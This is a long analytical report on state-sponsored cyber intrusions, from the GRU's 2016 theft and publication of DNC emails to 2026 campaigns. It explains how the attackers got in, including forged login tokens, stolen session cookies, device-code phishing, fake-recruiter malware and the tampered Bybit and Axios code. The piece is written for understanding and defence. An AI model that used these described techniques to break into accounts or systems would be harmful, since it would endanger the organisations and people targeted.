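The GRU had started preparing to publish much earlier. On 19 April, the day after entering the DNC's network, its officers registered the domain for a website called DCLeaks, after first trying to register "electionleaks". They opened the site on 8 June and described its founders as "American hacktivists". It drew more than a million page views before it closed in March 2017. Much of its material came from personal email accounts, including those of several Clinton campaign volunteers, and it also carried about 300 emails from Republicans.

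Publicizing the stolen documents involved little hacking. The officers had to invent Americans, run their Facebook and Twitter accounts, choose documents, and persuade reporters to look at them. They offered some reporters exclusives by giving them passwords to pages that were not yet public. Much of this resembled a deception operation aimed at journalists, although the documents were real.

Guccifer 2.0 was created more hurriedly. The DNC and CrowdStrike publicly blamed Russia on 14 June. The next afternoon, somebody using a Moscow server managed by Unit 74455 spent 37 minutes searching for English phrases, including "some hundred sheets" and "worldwide known". The persona's first blog post, published that evening, used several of those phrases and claimed that a lone hacker had broken into the DNC. The persona posed as a Romanian.

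The persona later sent a candidate for Congress documents about an opponent, at the candidate's request. It also sent a Florida lobbyist, who also published political news, 2.5 gigabytes of documents, including personal information on more than 2,000 Democratic donors.

WikiLeaks gave the GRU a far larger audience. On 22 June it wrote to Guccifer 2.0 that its own release would have "a much higher impact than what you are doing". Two weeks later it asked for anything related to Clinton before the Democratic convention, hoping for conflict between her supporters and those of her rival, Bernie Sanders. The officers had been trying to transfer the files since late June without success, and on 14 July they sent WikiLeaks encrypted instructions for reaching an online archive. WikiLeaks confirmed on 18 July that it had "the 1Gb or so archive". On 22 July, three days before the convention opened,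 it published more than 20,000 emails and other documents from the DNC. Sanders's supporters protested, and the DNC's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, resigned.

WikiLeaks released the first batch of Podesta's emails on 7 October, 200 days after the theft. It released another 32 batches over the following month, which kept the emails in the news until the election. Mueller concluded that the releases were designed and timed to damage Clinton's campaign.

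As at Sony, other people helped spread the material. According to *A Collusion Reading Diary* (Carney, Fry and colleagues, 2020), the fifth volume of the Senate committee's report found that Trump's campaign sought advance notice of the releases and planned its messaging around them. The campaign continued to promote the emails after the US government officially blamed Russia on 7 October.

After the documents were published, investigators also had to find out who had given them to WikiLeaks, because proof that Russian hackers had been in the DNC's network did not establish this. emptywheel's *The Black Hole Where SSCI's Current Understanding of WikiLeaks Is* (2020) quotes the Senate committee's finding that officials hesitated to publicly blame Russia until they had enough information about both the intrusion and the disclosures.

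### The claim that an insider leaked the DNC's emails

WikiLeaks never acknowledged that it had received the DNC's emails from the GRU. Its founder, Julian Assange, encouraged the idea that they had come from Seth Rich, a DNC employee who was killed in Washington on 10 July 2016. In August WikiLeaks offered a $20,000 reward for information about the killing. When an interviewer asked why it was so interested, Assange spoke of threats to "alleged Wikileaks sources". According to press reports that Mueller cites, Assange later told a congressman that the hack was an "inside job" and that he had physical proof. He did not publish any such proof.

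The timeline makes the claim somewhat plausible at first. Assange said on 12 June that WikiLeaks had emails relating to Clinton and would publish them. The first known message to WikiLeaks from either of the GRU's personas came two days later, and the transfer that investigators could document came a month after that, so sceptics can reasonably ask what Assange already had in June.

Assange may have meant different emails. In March WikiLeaks had published about 30,000 Clinton emails that the US government had released under freedom of information law, and he did not mention the DNC on 12 June. Later messages also make an earlier leak of the DNC's mail less likely. WikiLeaks asked Guccifer 2.0 for new DNC material on 22 June. The GRU sent instructions for reaching an archive four days after Rich's death, and on 18 July WikiLeaks confirmed receiving the archive and promised to release it that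 week, which it did.

Another argument for a leak relied on the timestamps of some of the published files. They seemed to show the files being copied faster than an internet connection from Washington to Russia would allow, which suggested a memory stick. emptywheel replied that the GRU had used leased computers inside the United States, so the first copy did not have to cross an ocean. The timestamps are weak evidence anyway, because a thief can copy stolen files again, and the new copies can carry new timestamps.

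Some critics also objected that the FBI had relied on CrowdStrike and had not examined the DNC's machines itself. According to Mueller's report, the FBI received complete copies (images) of the servers and the relevant traffic logs. The case against the GRU did not depend on CrowdStrike alone. Mueller's team traced the leased computer that had connected to the DNC's mail server between 25 May and 1 June, and the latest email that WikiLeaks published was dated 25 May. According to Brewington and colleagues, the malware from the DCCC contacted the same servers that the GRU had used to hack the German parliament in 2015.

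Both the GRU and WikiLeaks hid their communications, and Mueller could not rule out that intermediaries who visited Assange in the summer of 2016 had carried some of the stolen files to him. This leaves some uncertainty about how the files got from the GRU to WikiLeaks, but it does not support the claim that a DNC employee took the emails. A leak by an employee would not explain the break-in at the mail server or the GRU's messages about the archive.

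## 2014 to 2026: major state intrusions that began without phishing

As far as investigators can tell, the intrusions at RSA, Sony, Ukraine's power companies, Bangladesh Bank and the Democratic committees all began with a phishing email. In the same years and since, state-sponsored groups have also broken into the US Office of Personnel Management, tens of thousands of mail servers, Microsoft and the American telephone network, and nobody has published evidence that phishing let them into any of these.

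### The personnel office and the contractor's password

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds the US government's personnel files, and in 2014 it also ran most of the background checks for security clearances. On 7 May 2014 intruders logged in to its network using the credentials of an employee of KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that carried out such checks, and installed a backdoor. OPM had been watching the hackers behind an earlier intrusion since March and expelled them on 27 May, but it missed the KeyPoint login. By the time OPM discovered the second intrusion in April 2015, the intruders had copied background-check records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million.

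The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) did not enforce a second factor for most remote logins, so a username and password were enough. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. In 2016, a House committee published a detailed timeline of the breach, but nobody has shown publicly how the intruders got the KeyPoint employee's credentials. They may have phished them. Nobody has established how the earlier hackers got into OPM, partly because the agency kept too few logs.

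### Poisoned software updates

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers working for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor to it. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it out as a normal update. About 18,000 customers installed it from March 2020 onwards. The hackers pursued only a small share of them, and in February 2021 the White House put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

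Nobody at those agencies had to make a mistake, since security advisers recommend installing updates promptly. The SVR hackers are the group called Cozy Bear, which CrowdStrike had found in the DNC's network in 2016.

In May 2021 SolarWinds said that it still did not know how the hackers had first got into its network. It listed three possibilities: a flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or targeted phishing. The campaign may therefore have begun with phishing, even though the hackers reached SolarWinds's customers through its Orion software. The hackers also got into some victims' networks without Orion. The acting head of CISA said in January 2021 that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

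Russian military intelligence had used a similar method three years earlier. In June 2017 the GRU's Unit 74455 hid NotPetya, a wiper disguised as ransomware, in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The wiper spread far beyond Ukraine. The United States accuses the same unit of emailing infected documents to Ukraine's power companies in 2015, so the unit had both methods available.

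### Microsoft's signing key and an old test account

When someone logs in to an online service, the service gives their browser a token, which proves who they are while they stay logged in. The service signs each token with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can forge tokens for other users. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of an error, Microsoft's business email service also accepted tokens signed with that key.

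From May 2023 the hackers read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. They bypassed the login, so they didn't need a password or a mistake by any of these people, and a phishing-resistant login would not have helped. The State Department detected the intrusion in June from unusual entries in its mail logs.

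Nobody knows how the hackers got the key. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that they had found it in a crash report after taking over an engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded the next year that Microsoft had no evidence of this and could not say how or when the hackers stole the key.

Cozy Bear, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, broke into Microsoft itself a few months later by guessing a password. It made only a few guesses on a limited number of accounts, to avoid attracting attention or locking them, and in late November 2023 it got into an old test account that had no second factor. The hackers then found an old test application with wide permissions in Microsoft's main network and used it to give themselves access to the mailboxes of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January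 2024.

### Servers and routers that anyone can reach

Many organisations run their email on their own machines with Microsoft's Exchange software. From early January 2021, a group that Microsoft calls Hafnium attacked these servers with four zero-days. The hackers only needed to reach a server over the internet, which most mail servers have to allow. Microsoft released fixes on 2 March. By then other groups had joined in, and the intruders got into tens of thousands of servers worldwide. In July the United States and its allies blamed hackers connected with China's Ministry of State Security.

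The Chinese group Salt Typhoon entered telephone companies through routers. By the end of 2024, American officials had counted at least nine US telecoms companies that were hacked. The hackers collected call records and reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. One administrator's account gave them control of more than 100,000 routers, according to the White House.

Accounts of how the group got in differ. In August 2025 American and allied agencies said that it had exploited publicly known flaws in routers and firewalls, and that they had seen no zero-days used. Cisco, which made many of the routers, had reported in February that it found signs of an exploited flaw in only one of the cases it had investigated. In the others the hackers had logged in with valid credentials, and Cisco could not fully explain where these came from. Cisco has an interest in blaming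 passwords rather than its products, but both accounts could be right, because the agencies were describing victims in many countries with equipment from several makers.

The important cases of 2025 were similar. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response company, reports that at least two groups exploited a zero-day in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the fixes of 20 and 21 July, and three more did so afterwards. A suspected Chinese espionage group mostly explored the networks and secured its foothold, while criminals used the same flaw to install ransomware. At least four groups exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before the fix in April, and six did so afterwards. Several of these groups were suspected Chinese espionage groups.

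State groups have also kept entering through suppliers. Mandiant found that a suspected cluster of a Chinese group it calls UNC5221 had broken into a provider of online software and then into its customers, looking for files on US national security and international trade. A group that overlaps with Salt Typhoon also stole data from organisations through their service providers, as did a suspected part of APT44, Mandiant's name for the GRU's Unit 74455. In October 2025 F5, whose equipment manages traffic in many large networks, disclosed that state hackers had stolen source code and details of flaws it had not yet fixed. Like the SecurID data taken from RSA, this could help the thieves attack the company's customers. F5 did not explain in its announcement how they had got in.

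The Slovak security company ESET reported that attackers exploited mail servers running MDaemon, an Exchange competitor, in an extensive campaign in Ukraine in 2026. ESET lists the campaign among Russian-aligned activity for April to September. A North Korean group that used to trick software developers with fake job interviews has started inserting malicious code into public and private software projects. It gains access with credentials harvested from developers, so these intrusions may still begin with deception. Attackers are also beginning to use AI to exploit software flaws, and TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found Chinese-aligned groups using it to improve their exploits.

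The word "entry" is hard to apply to two routes. ESET reported in 2025 that four Chinese-aligned groups gained access by intercepting and altering their victims' network traffic, which works best when the hackers control a device that the traffic passes through. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) describes a second route, in which one state-aligned group shares its access with another so that the second can skip the break-in. ESET may have seen something like this at a mobile data provider in Uzbekistan, where one Iranian-aligned group appears to have taken over from another. The second group would not have needed to send a phishing email, even if the first had used one to get in.

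### What the figures count

The clearest figures on targeted attackers are old. Symantec, an American security company, counted 140 organised groups in its *ISTR* (2018), most of them state-sponsored and a few private. It found that 71% had used spear-phishing emails and 24% had used watering holes, which are websites that attackers infect because their targets are likely to visit them. It also found that 6% had tampered with software updates and 3% had attacked web servers directly. Symantec repeated the analysis in *ISTR 24* (2019).

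| | 2018 report | 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
| Groups known to Symantec | 140 | 155 |
| Had used spear phishing | 71% | 65% |
| No known entry route | 20% | 27% |
| Had used spear phishing, among groups with a known route | 89% | 89% |

The last row is calculated from the rows above it. Among groups whose entry route Symantec knew, the share using spear phishing was the same in both reports. The overall share fell only because Symantec did not know the route for a larger share of groups in the later report.

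These figures count groups rather than intrusions, so a group that once got in with a phishing email and has exploited servers ever since still belongs to the 71%. Symantec's 20 most active groups had each broken into an average of 42 organisations over three years, and the percentage does not show how many of those break-ins began with an email. Yet a Symantec press release misstated the finding, claiming that 71% of all targeted attacks in the previous year had started with spear phishing.

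The North Korean hackers who attacked Sony, whom security companies call Lazarus, certainly used spear phishing, so a count by group would include them under phishing. But in May 2017 they released WannaCry, a program that encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers and spread by itself through a flaw in Windows. Many early reports assumed that it had arrived by email, but researchers then found that it searched the internet for vulnerable machines. If intrusions were counted instead, WannaCry would outweigh everything else Lazarus did.

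Symantec may also have overestimated how common phishing was. It sold email filters and anti-virus software, which catch malicious attachments on office computers but are much less likely to detect someone changing a router's settings.

Mandiant's figures are current and count intrusions, but they combine espionage with crime. In the 2025 investigations where Mandiant could identify the first step, attackers exploited a software flaw in 32% of cases, persuaded someone by telephone in 11% and sent a phishing email in 6%. Email's share was 22% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, though some of the latest drop may be because Mandiant now counts live conversations separately from emails.

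According to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers seen in 2025, up from 8% the year before. If they were also behind 16% of the investigations, email phishing could have opened anywhere from none of the espionage cases to three in eight, the share if every phishing case was espionage. Mandiant's published totals don't narrow that range. They are also a poor guide to espionage groups' use of telephone lures, because criminals ran the two long campaigns that Mandiant uses as examples.

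Some phishing is probably counted under other categories. Mandiant's stolen-credentials category, which accounts for 9% of cases, typically covers incidents in which the first trace is an intruder logging in with a valid password. The 2016 DNC breach would have looked like that to anyone who examined only the DNC's network, because the GRU entered it with a DCCC employee's credentials. The Lockheed Martin intruder of 2011 logged in with a business partner's credentials, and the OPM intruders with a contractor's.

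Another 6% of Mandiant's cases involved insiders, most of them North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false or stolen identities. They deceived their employers for months, but phishing counts don't include them.

Microsoft's reports are even less useful. In *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), attacks solely for espionage were 4% of those with a known motive, so its general figures are almost entirely about crime. Microsoft's latest Digital Defense Report (2026) calls people "a heavily exploited initial-access path". It also lists attacks on open-source software and on edge devices (routers, firewalls and similar machines at a network's boundary) among the worst threats expected in the coming year, but neither finding distinguishes states from criminals.

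ESET writes specifically about state-aligned groups, but it publishes selected cases instead of percentages and warns that they are only a subset of what it knows. Its 2026 report covers both the attacks on Ukrainian mail servers and Lazarus's use of job offers to approach drone companies. In Help Net Security's *Russia-linked hackers intensify attacks as global APT activity shifts*, Jean-Ian Boutin, ESET's director of threat research, named infected removable drives, edge devices and spear phishing as the entry routes of Chinese-aligned groups, but did not rank them.

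### Why some cases become famous

A phishing attack leaves a message that people can find and read. Somebody uploaded the RSA email to VirusTotal, and the Sony email was still on an employee's hard drive. The senders also needed email and social media accounts, and the records of these accounts let Shields trace the Sony hackers from one to the next. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a router may leave only a line in a log, and many organisations delete their logs after a few months.

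Spies often stay undetected for months. Mandiant's espionage cases in 2025 had a median of 122 days between entry and discovery, compared with 14 days for all its cases. In September 2025 Google described a campaign in which suspected Chinese hackers used a backdoor called Brickstorm and stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. In many of these networks, the evidence of the first break-in was gone by the time investigators arrived. Symantec also found this in 2018, and added that careful groups remove their tools from computers they no longer need.

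Phishing is also easy to explain. Readers immediately understand that John Podesta's staff misjudged an email, but they need a paragraph of background to understand the theft of the signing key.

But most of the phishing cases became famous for what the hackers did afterwards. They wrecked Sony's computers, blacked out part of Ukraine, stole $81 million and published a party's emails in an election year. Such operations are rare. Of Symantec's 140 groups, 90% gathered intelligence, and only 6% had ever used destructive malware. An ordinary spying operation may never become public, however the hackers got in. Gavin O'Gorman, a Symantec researcher, said that the groups with the best security were "probably the ones we don't know about". A list of famous intrusions leaves those groups out, and nobody can tell whether they phish more or less than the others.

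Some biases instead understate the role of phishing. When hackers exploit a flaw in a widely used product, its maker has to warn every customer, so an attack on Exchange or SharePoint becomes news even where little was stolen. Companies like Mandiant mostly work for organisations, so their statistics are unlikely to include people who lose a personal mailbox, as Podesta did. Yet groups like the GRU's Unit 26165 phished thousands of personal accounts belonging to officials, activists and journalists.

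### How often phishing opens a major state intrusion

Phishing is a normal method for state groups. Nearly nine in ten of the groups whose methods Symantec knew had used it by 2018, and ESET was still finding it in 2026. But state groups can also break in without it. The attacks on Exchange servers and the password guessing at Microsoft did not require deceiving an employee.

No source supports a percentage for how many major state intrusions began with spear phishing. A tally of the well-known cases would be unreliable because there is no complete list, and the result would depend on whether "major" meant the most damage, the most victims or the most valuable secrets. The largest known espionage cases in the United States since 2020 started with compromised software updates, server flaws, a stolen key and weak or stolen passwords. Those cases and Mandiant's falling figures for phishing are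 some evidence of a shift away from email, but the evidence is weakened by gaps in what is known about how several intrusions began. Nobody has published how the hackers obtained the KeyPoint password, Microsoft's key or many of the logins to the telephone companies' routers, and SolarWinds could not rule out a phishing email.

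## 2017 to 2026: stronger logins and longer deceptions

In early 2017 Google began requiring all its employees to log in with a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer and replaces typed codes. The fake Google page that captured John Podesta's password in 2016 would have obtained nothing reusable from a security key. State hackers have since put more effort into getting around the login, and some of their deceptions now last for months. Stronger logins probably explain part of that change, but hackers also had a new reason to be patient, because deceiving one well-chosen engineer could now lead them to hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

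### How a security key works

When a user registers a security key with a website, the device creates a pair of linked numbers for that site. The device never reveals the private number. The site stores the public number, which can check the device's signatures but cannot produce them. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge, and the browser passes it to the device with the address of the requesting page. The user touches the device, which signs the challenge and the address with the private number, and the site checks the signature.

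An attacker running a fake page can fetch a real challenge from the genuine site and pass it on to the user's device. But the browser reports the fake page's address, and the device has no private number for that address, so it can't sign the challenge. Even if it could, the genuine site would reject the signature because it would cover the wrong address. A user who is completely fooled by the fake page therefore still can't give the attacker a working login.

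Passwords and typed codes are not tied to a site's address in this way. If a user types a six-digit code into a fake page, the attacker can enter it on the genuine site until it expires. A thief who stole a site's whole list of public numbers could not use it to log in, unlike a thief who had RSA's SecurID seeds.

A passkey works the same way, except that the private number is usually stored in a phone, a laptop or a password manager, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Some services copy passkeys between a person's devices, which makes the account used to copy them a target too.

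### Results at Google and Cloudflare

In July 2018 Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. Employees had previously used one-time codes from a phone app. A spokesperson said more cautiously that Google had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". Google did not say how many takeovers it had suffered while its staff used codes, so outsiders cannot calculate the improvement. Still, about eighteen months without a known takeover is a good record for a company that state hackers had broken into before. Google's engineers had also studied a two-year deployment that began inside the company. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, concluded that the keys improved both security and user satisfaction, though the engineers were judging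 a system they had helped to build.

In the summer of 2022, attackers, apparently criminals, sent very similar phishing messages to staff at two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. They broke into Twilio. Cloudflare (2022) reported that some of its employees also fell for the messages, but that the attackers got into none of its systems because every application required a physical security key.

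The fake page asked for a password and then for a typed code, which it relayed to the attackers so that they could use it before it expired. Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords but could not supply a code, because their security keys do not produce one. The two companies differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the attackers could not log in even though some Cloudflare staff believed the lure. The page also tried to download remote-control software to the victims' computers, which a security key cannot prevent. Cloudflare said that its other defences would have blocked the installation.

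### How far these logins have spread

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that publishes the passkey standards, estimated in May 2026 that 5 billion passkeys were in use. Its survey of 1,400 decision-makers found that 68% of their organisations had deployed passkeys for staff or were doing so. But 57% still relied mainly on login methods that attackers can defeat with a fake page, and only 28% had got rid of passwords entirely. The survey covered only organisations with at least 500 employees, which leaves out most political campaigns and think tanks.

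People use passkeys much less often than they could. Biometric Update's *New benchmarking tool shows passkeys boost conversion success* reported figures from October 2025 for large services including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Of their accounts, 93% could use a passkey and 36% had one, but only 26% of logins used one. A year later Dashlane (2026), which sells a password manager, still put the share below three in ten at Google, which led its ranking.

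Even many specialists still use passwords at work. Yubico, which makes security keys, and Okta, which sells login software, surveyed 1,890 technology and security professionals in nine countries. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 87% said they were familiar with passkeys, but 43% signed in to work with a username and password, the most common answer. About half had received a password when they started their job.

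Both companies profit from such findings, but their figures are fairly consistent with the FIDO Alliance's. The figures may understate the problem, because an account with a passkey is still open to phishing if it also accepts a password and a code. The fake page can ask for those instead.

### What a strong login does not stop

A security key does not stop a malicious program that the user has agreed to run. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network-equipment maker Cisco, described one such campaign in September 2026. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that Chinese state-backed hackers affected or targeted 16 organisations in eight Asian countries between September 2025 and July 2026. Most victims first received phishing emails with decoy documents, such as invitations that imitated real events. The hackers then installed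 a backdoor called Antino and used it to explore networks and copy files. Cisco counted about 350 compromised computers.

A program of this kind can also copy the session cookie that the browser stores after the user logs in, which lets the attacker take over the session. A phishing-resistant login protects the cookie from a fake page, but not from a program on the user's own computer. The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 used stolen sessions of this kind.

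State groups have also persuaded victims to approve the attacker's login on the genuine site. Televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard often show a short code, which the owner enters on a phone or computer. The owner logs in there, and the service gives the device a token that keeps it logged in. In device-code phishing, the attacker's computer requests the code, and the attacker sends it to the victim with a false explanation.

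Several Russian groups used this method against Microsoft accounts. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes one that had been active since August 2024 and targeted governments, defence companies, universities and many other organisations. Its members probably first contacted people on WhatsApp, Signal or Microsoft Teams, posing as a prominent person in the target's field. After building some rapport, they sent an invitation to an online meeting that presented the code as the meeting ID. The victim entered it on Microsoft's real page. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are using legitimate Microsoft feature to compromise M365 accounts*, victims also entered their password and second factor if the login required them. A security key would not have helped, because the page asking for it was genuine.

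The deception gave the group a working token, and most of what followed needed little technical skill. The intruders searched the victim's mail for words such as "password", "admin" and "ministry", copied the messages they found, and sent new device-code lures to colleagues from the victim's account. In February 2025 Microsoft saw them also register their own computer with the victim's organisation, which gave them broader access to its resources.

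The American security company Volexity, which also investigated these attacks, found the method more effective than most other spear phishing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Target Microsoft 365 Accounts with Device Code Phishing*. Volexity published no success rate. Organisations that don't need device-code login can simply switch it off to prevent such attacks, as Microsoft recommends.

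Volexity's *Phishing for Codes* reported that Russian groups were using device codes less after the publicity. From early March 2025 they were asking targets to send back a different kind of Microsoft login code, which also let the hackers add their own devices to the organisation's system and download mail.

Criminals then adopted the older method, device code phishing. In 2026 Microsoft described a large campaign that was consistent with the emergence of EvilTokens, a phishing kit sold as a service. A device code normally expires after 15 minutes, but these attackers generated codes on demand, so a code could no longer expire while the email sat unread.

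### Fake recruiters and the Ronin theft

North Korean groups had been approaching people with fake job offers for years, and in 2022 one such offer led to one of the largest thefts on record. The target was Ronin, a network for moving cryptocurrency in and out of *Axie Infinity*, an online game made by the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis. Withdrawals needed approval from any five of the network's nine validator computers.

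According to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, recruiters for a fake company approached Sky Mavis staff on LinkedIn. A senior engineer went through several interviews and received a very generous job offer as a PDF, which installed spyware when opened. The Block relied on two anonymous sources, but Sky Mavis said that spear phishing had compromised an employee who had since left, and that the attackers had used this access to reach its validators.

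The deception therefore infected one computer, and the attackers still had to reach the validators from there. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. The fifth they needed belonged to an organisation of the game's players, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022 the thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $620 million, more than seven times what North Korean hackers had kept from Bangladesh Bank. Sky Mavis noticed only six days later, when a user could not withdraw money. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in April.

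This time the thieves could move the money out of the victim's reach within minutes, without accomplices who had bank accounts in Manila, and no bank could recall a payment. They still had to launder the money.

In late 2024 Microsoft described a North Korean group it calls Sapphire Sleet, whose members posed as recruiters and asked candidates to complete a "skills assessment" by downloading code that installed malware. More often they posed as investors and arranged an online meeting. The target saw a frozen screen or an error message, asked for help and received a script that was supposed to repair the connection but installed malware. The group then searched the computer for cryptocurrency wallets and credentials. It stole more than $10 million from several companies in six months.

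Espionage groups use job offers too. According to ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026), Lazarus probably approached drone companies because North Korea wants to learn how to build the kinds of drones used in Ukraine.

These lures suit their targets because programmers routinely run other people's code in interviews, and job applicants have good reason not to tell their employer's security team. The attacker can also choose someone with unusual access. With a broad mailing, the attacker gets whoever happens to open it, and at RSA the intruders then had to work through several layers of accounts.

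### The developer's computer behind the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, by attacking another company, Safe, rather than Bybit itself. Several Bybit managers had to approve each transfer from the exchange's reserves, which they did on a website run by Safe.

In March, Safe published findings from an investigation with Mandiant. On 4 February, one of its developers had used a work laptop to run a project that posed as a stock-trading simulator and contained malware. Investigators thought the attackers had probably persuaded the developer to run it, as the same group had done to others, but no public account describes the conversation. The intruders had removed their malware and cleared the command history.

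The developer was one of the few people who could change Safe's systems on Amazon's cloud service, which required a second factor. The attackers tried and failed to register their own device as that factor. They got around the requirement by copying the tokens of sessions the developer had already opened. Those sessions lasted at most twelve hours, so the attackers had to work during the developer's working hours.

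On 19 February the attackers altered the code of Safe's website. The new code acted only when Bybit was making a transfer. Two days later Bybit's managers saw an ordinary transfer on their screens and approved it with hardware signing devices. But the altered site had sent those devices a different instruction, which gave the attackers control of the reserve. About two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored the original code. The FBI blamed North Korea within a week.

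The managers' signatures were genuine. The devices protected the signing keys as designed, but the managers had no easy way to read what they were signing. The deception had given the attackers access to one laptop, and for the remaining seventeen days they needed people who understood cloud systems, Safe's website and the contract that held Bybit's money.

### Software maintainers in 2026

Many widely used software components depend on a few volunteer maintainers, who can publish a new version to everybody. In March 2026 attackers reached Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios. Other software uses Axios to fetch data over the internet, and programmers download it about 100 million times a week.

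Saayman later said that somebody posing as a company's founder had invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a Teams video meeting. A message said that something on his computer was out of date, and the supposed update he installed was a remote-control program. He used a second factor on his accounts, but the attackers now controlled the computer he logged in from. The approach had begun about two weeks earlier.

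On 31 March the attackers used his account to publish two altered versions of Axios, which stayed available for about three hours and installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. Microsoft named Sapphire Sleet, which fits the faked meeting problems Microsoft had described in 2024. The attackers had fairly little technical work to do after gaining the foothold, because the normal update system delivered the backdoor. They had to build and test it beforehand, though, and anyone exploiting the infected computers would have had to sort through them.

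Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $285 million the next day and traced the theft to people its staff had known for six months. These people had presented themselves as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors in person at conferences, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Drift suspected that shared code or a test version of an app had infected contributors' devices. The attackers then obtained advance approvals for transactions that gave them control of the exchange. Drift attributed the operation to North Korea with medium to high confidence, and said the people its staff had met were intermediaries and not North Korean.

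Attackers can also compromise software projects without a conversation. A criminal group, TeamPCP, mainly used stolen access tokens to alter the security scanner Trivy in March 2026 and then LiteLLM, a component that connects programs to AI models.

### A trusted adviser's account

Microsoft disclosed in August 2024 that Iranian hackers had sent a spear-phishing email in June to a senior official of a US presidential campaign. The email came from a former senior adviser's hacked account, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed the deception. Donald Trump's campaign then said foreign hackers had stolen its documents. News organisations reported that the account belonged to Roger Stone, a long-time adviser to Trump, who said the authorities had told him about the compromise.

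Microsoft did not say whether the email had worked. A US grand jury later indicted three members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, though no court has tested the charges. The indictment accuses them of breaking into the personal accounts of campaign officials and others connected with the campaign from May 2024, and of stealing campaign documents and emails. The deception therefore gave the attackers access to mailboxes, as it had with Podesta, and the public account describes no movement through the campaign's own network.

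Once they had access, the hackers mostly copied mail, and the operation failed when they tried to get the material published. They sent excerpts to people associated with Joe Biden's campaign, none of whom replied, according to the grand jury. From July somebody calling himself "Robert" offered news organisations internal documents, including a file on the weaknesses of J. D. Vance, the vice-presidential candidate. Politico, the New York Times and the Washington Post did not publish the documents. An independent journalist published the Vance file in late September, but it drew far less attention than the Democrats' emails had in 2016. Since the thefts were similar, the difference was mainly in how editors treated the material, although the documents may also have been duller.

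### The approaches to AI policy experts

In 2026 a China-aligned group took even longer to reach the harmful part of its message. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes emails that the group, which Proofpoint calls TA419, sent to American specialists in artificial intelligence policy. The first went out on 8 July, according to Greig. The early emails appeared to come from Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official, and later ones from Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. They invited recipients to join an advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report on export controls, neither of which existed.

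The first message contained no request for a password and no malicious link or file for a mail filter to detect. The group sent a link only after the target replied. It led through several websites to a fake page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, explains that the page displayed an imitation browser window containing a Microsoft login. The group made it by adapting a freely available tool. The page relayed the login to Microsoft and aimed to capture the password and the resulting session, even if the victim passed a second-factor check. A phishing-resistant login would have stopped this because it checks the page's real address, which the imitation window could not change.

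Writing individual replies takes the attackers time, but they learn from a target's reply that the person already believes the story. The work is also getting faster because state groups now use AI models to help write such messages. TA419 could also use current disputes in its stories. In February it had posed as a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military's use of the company's models.

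Nobody has said publicly whether the July campaign worked. Proofpoint did not name the targets, but the Reuters report *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. It did not directly connect the group with the Chinese government, which denies conducting such espionage.

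TA419 has no known victims, so there is no record of what it would have done with a stolen account. One possibility, based on evidence about two other groups, is that some teams break into accounts and leave the rest to others. In July 2026 Microsoft concluded that the people behind the 2024–25 device-code campaign were a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, the SVR group also known as Cozy Bear, that specialises in gaining initial access. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes a China-linked group that impersonated known individuals and technology companies and whose role was probably limited to getting into email accounts. Citizen Lab thought the group might be working under a specific contract, in which case someone else presumably read the mail.

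## 2024 to 2026: AI in targeted phishing and in the work that follows

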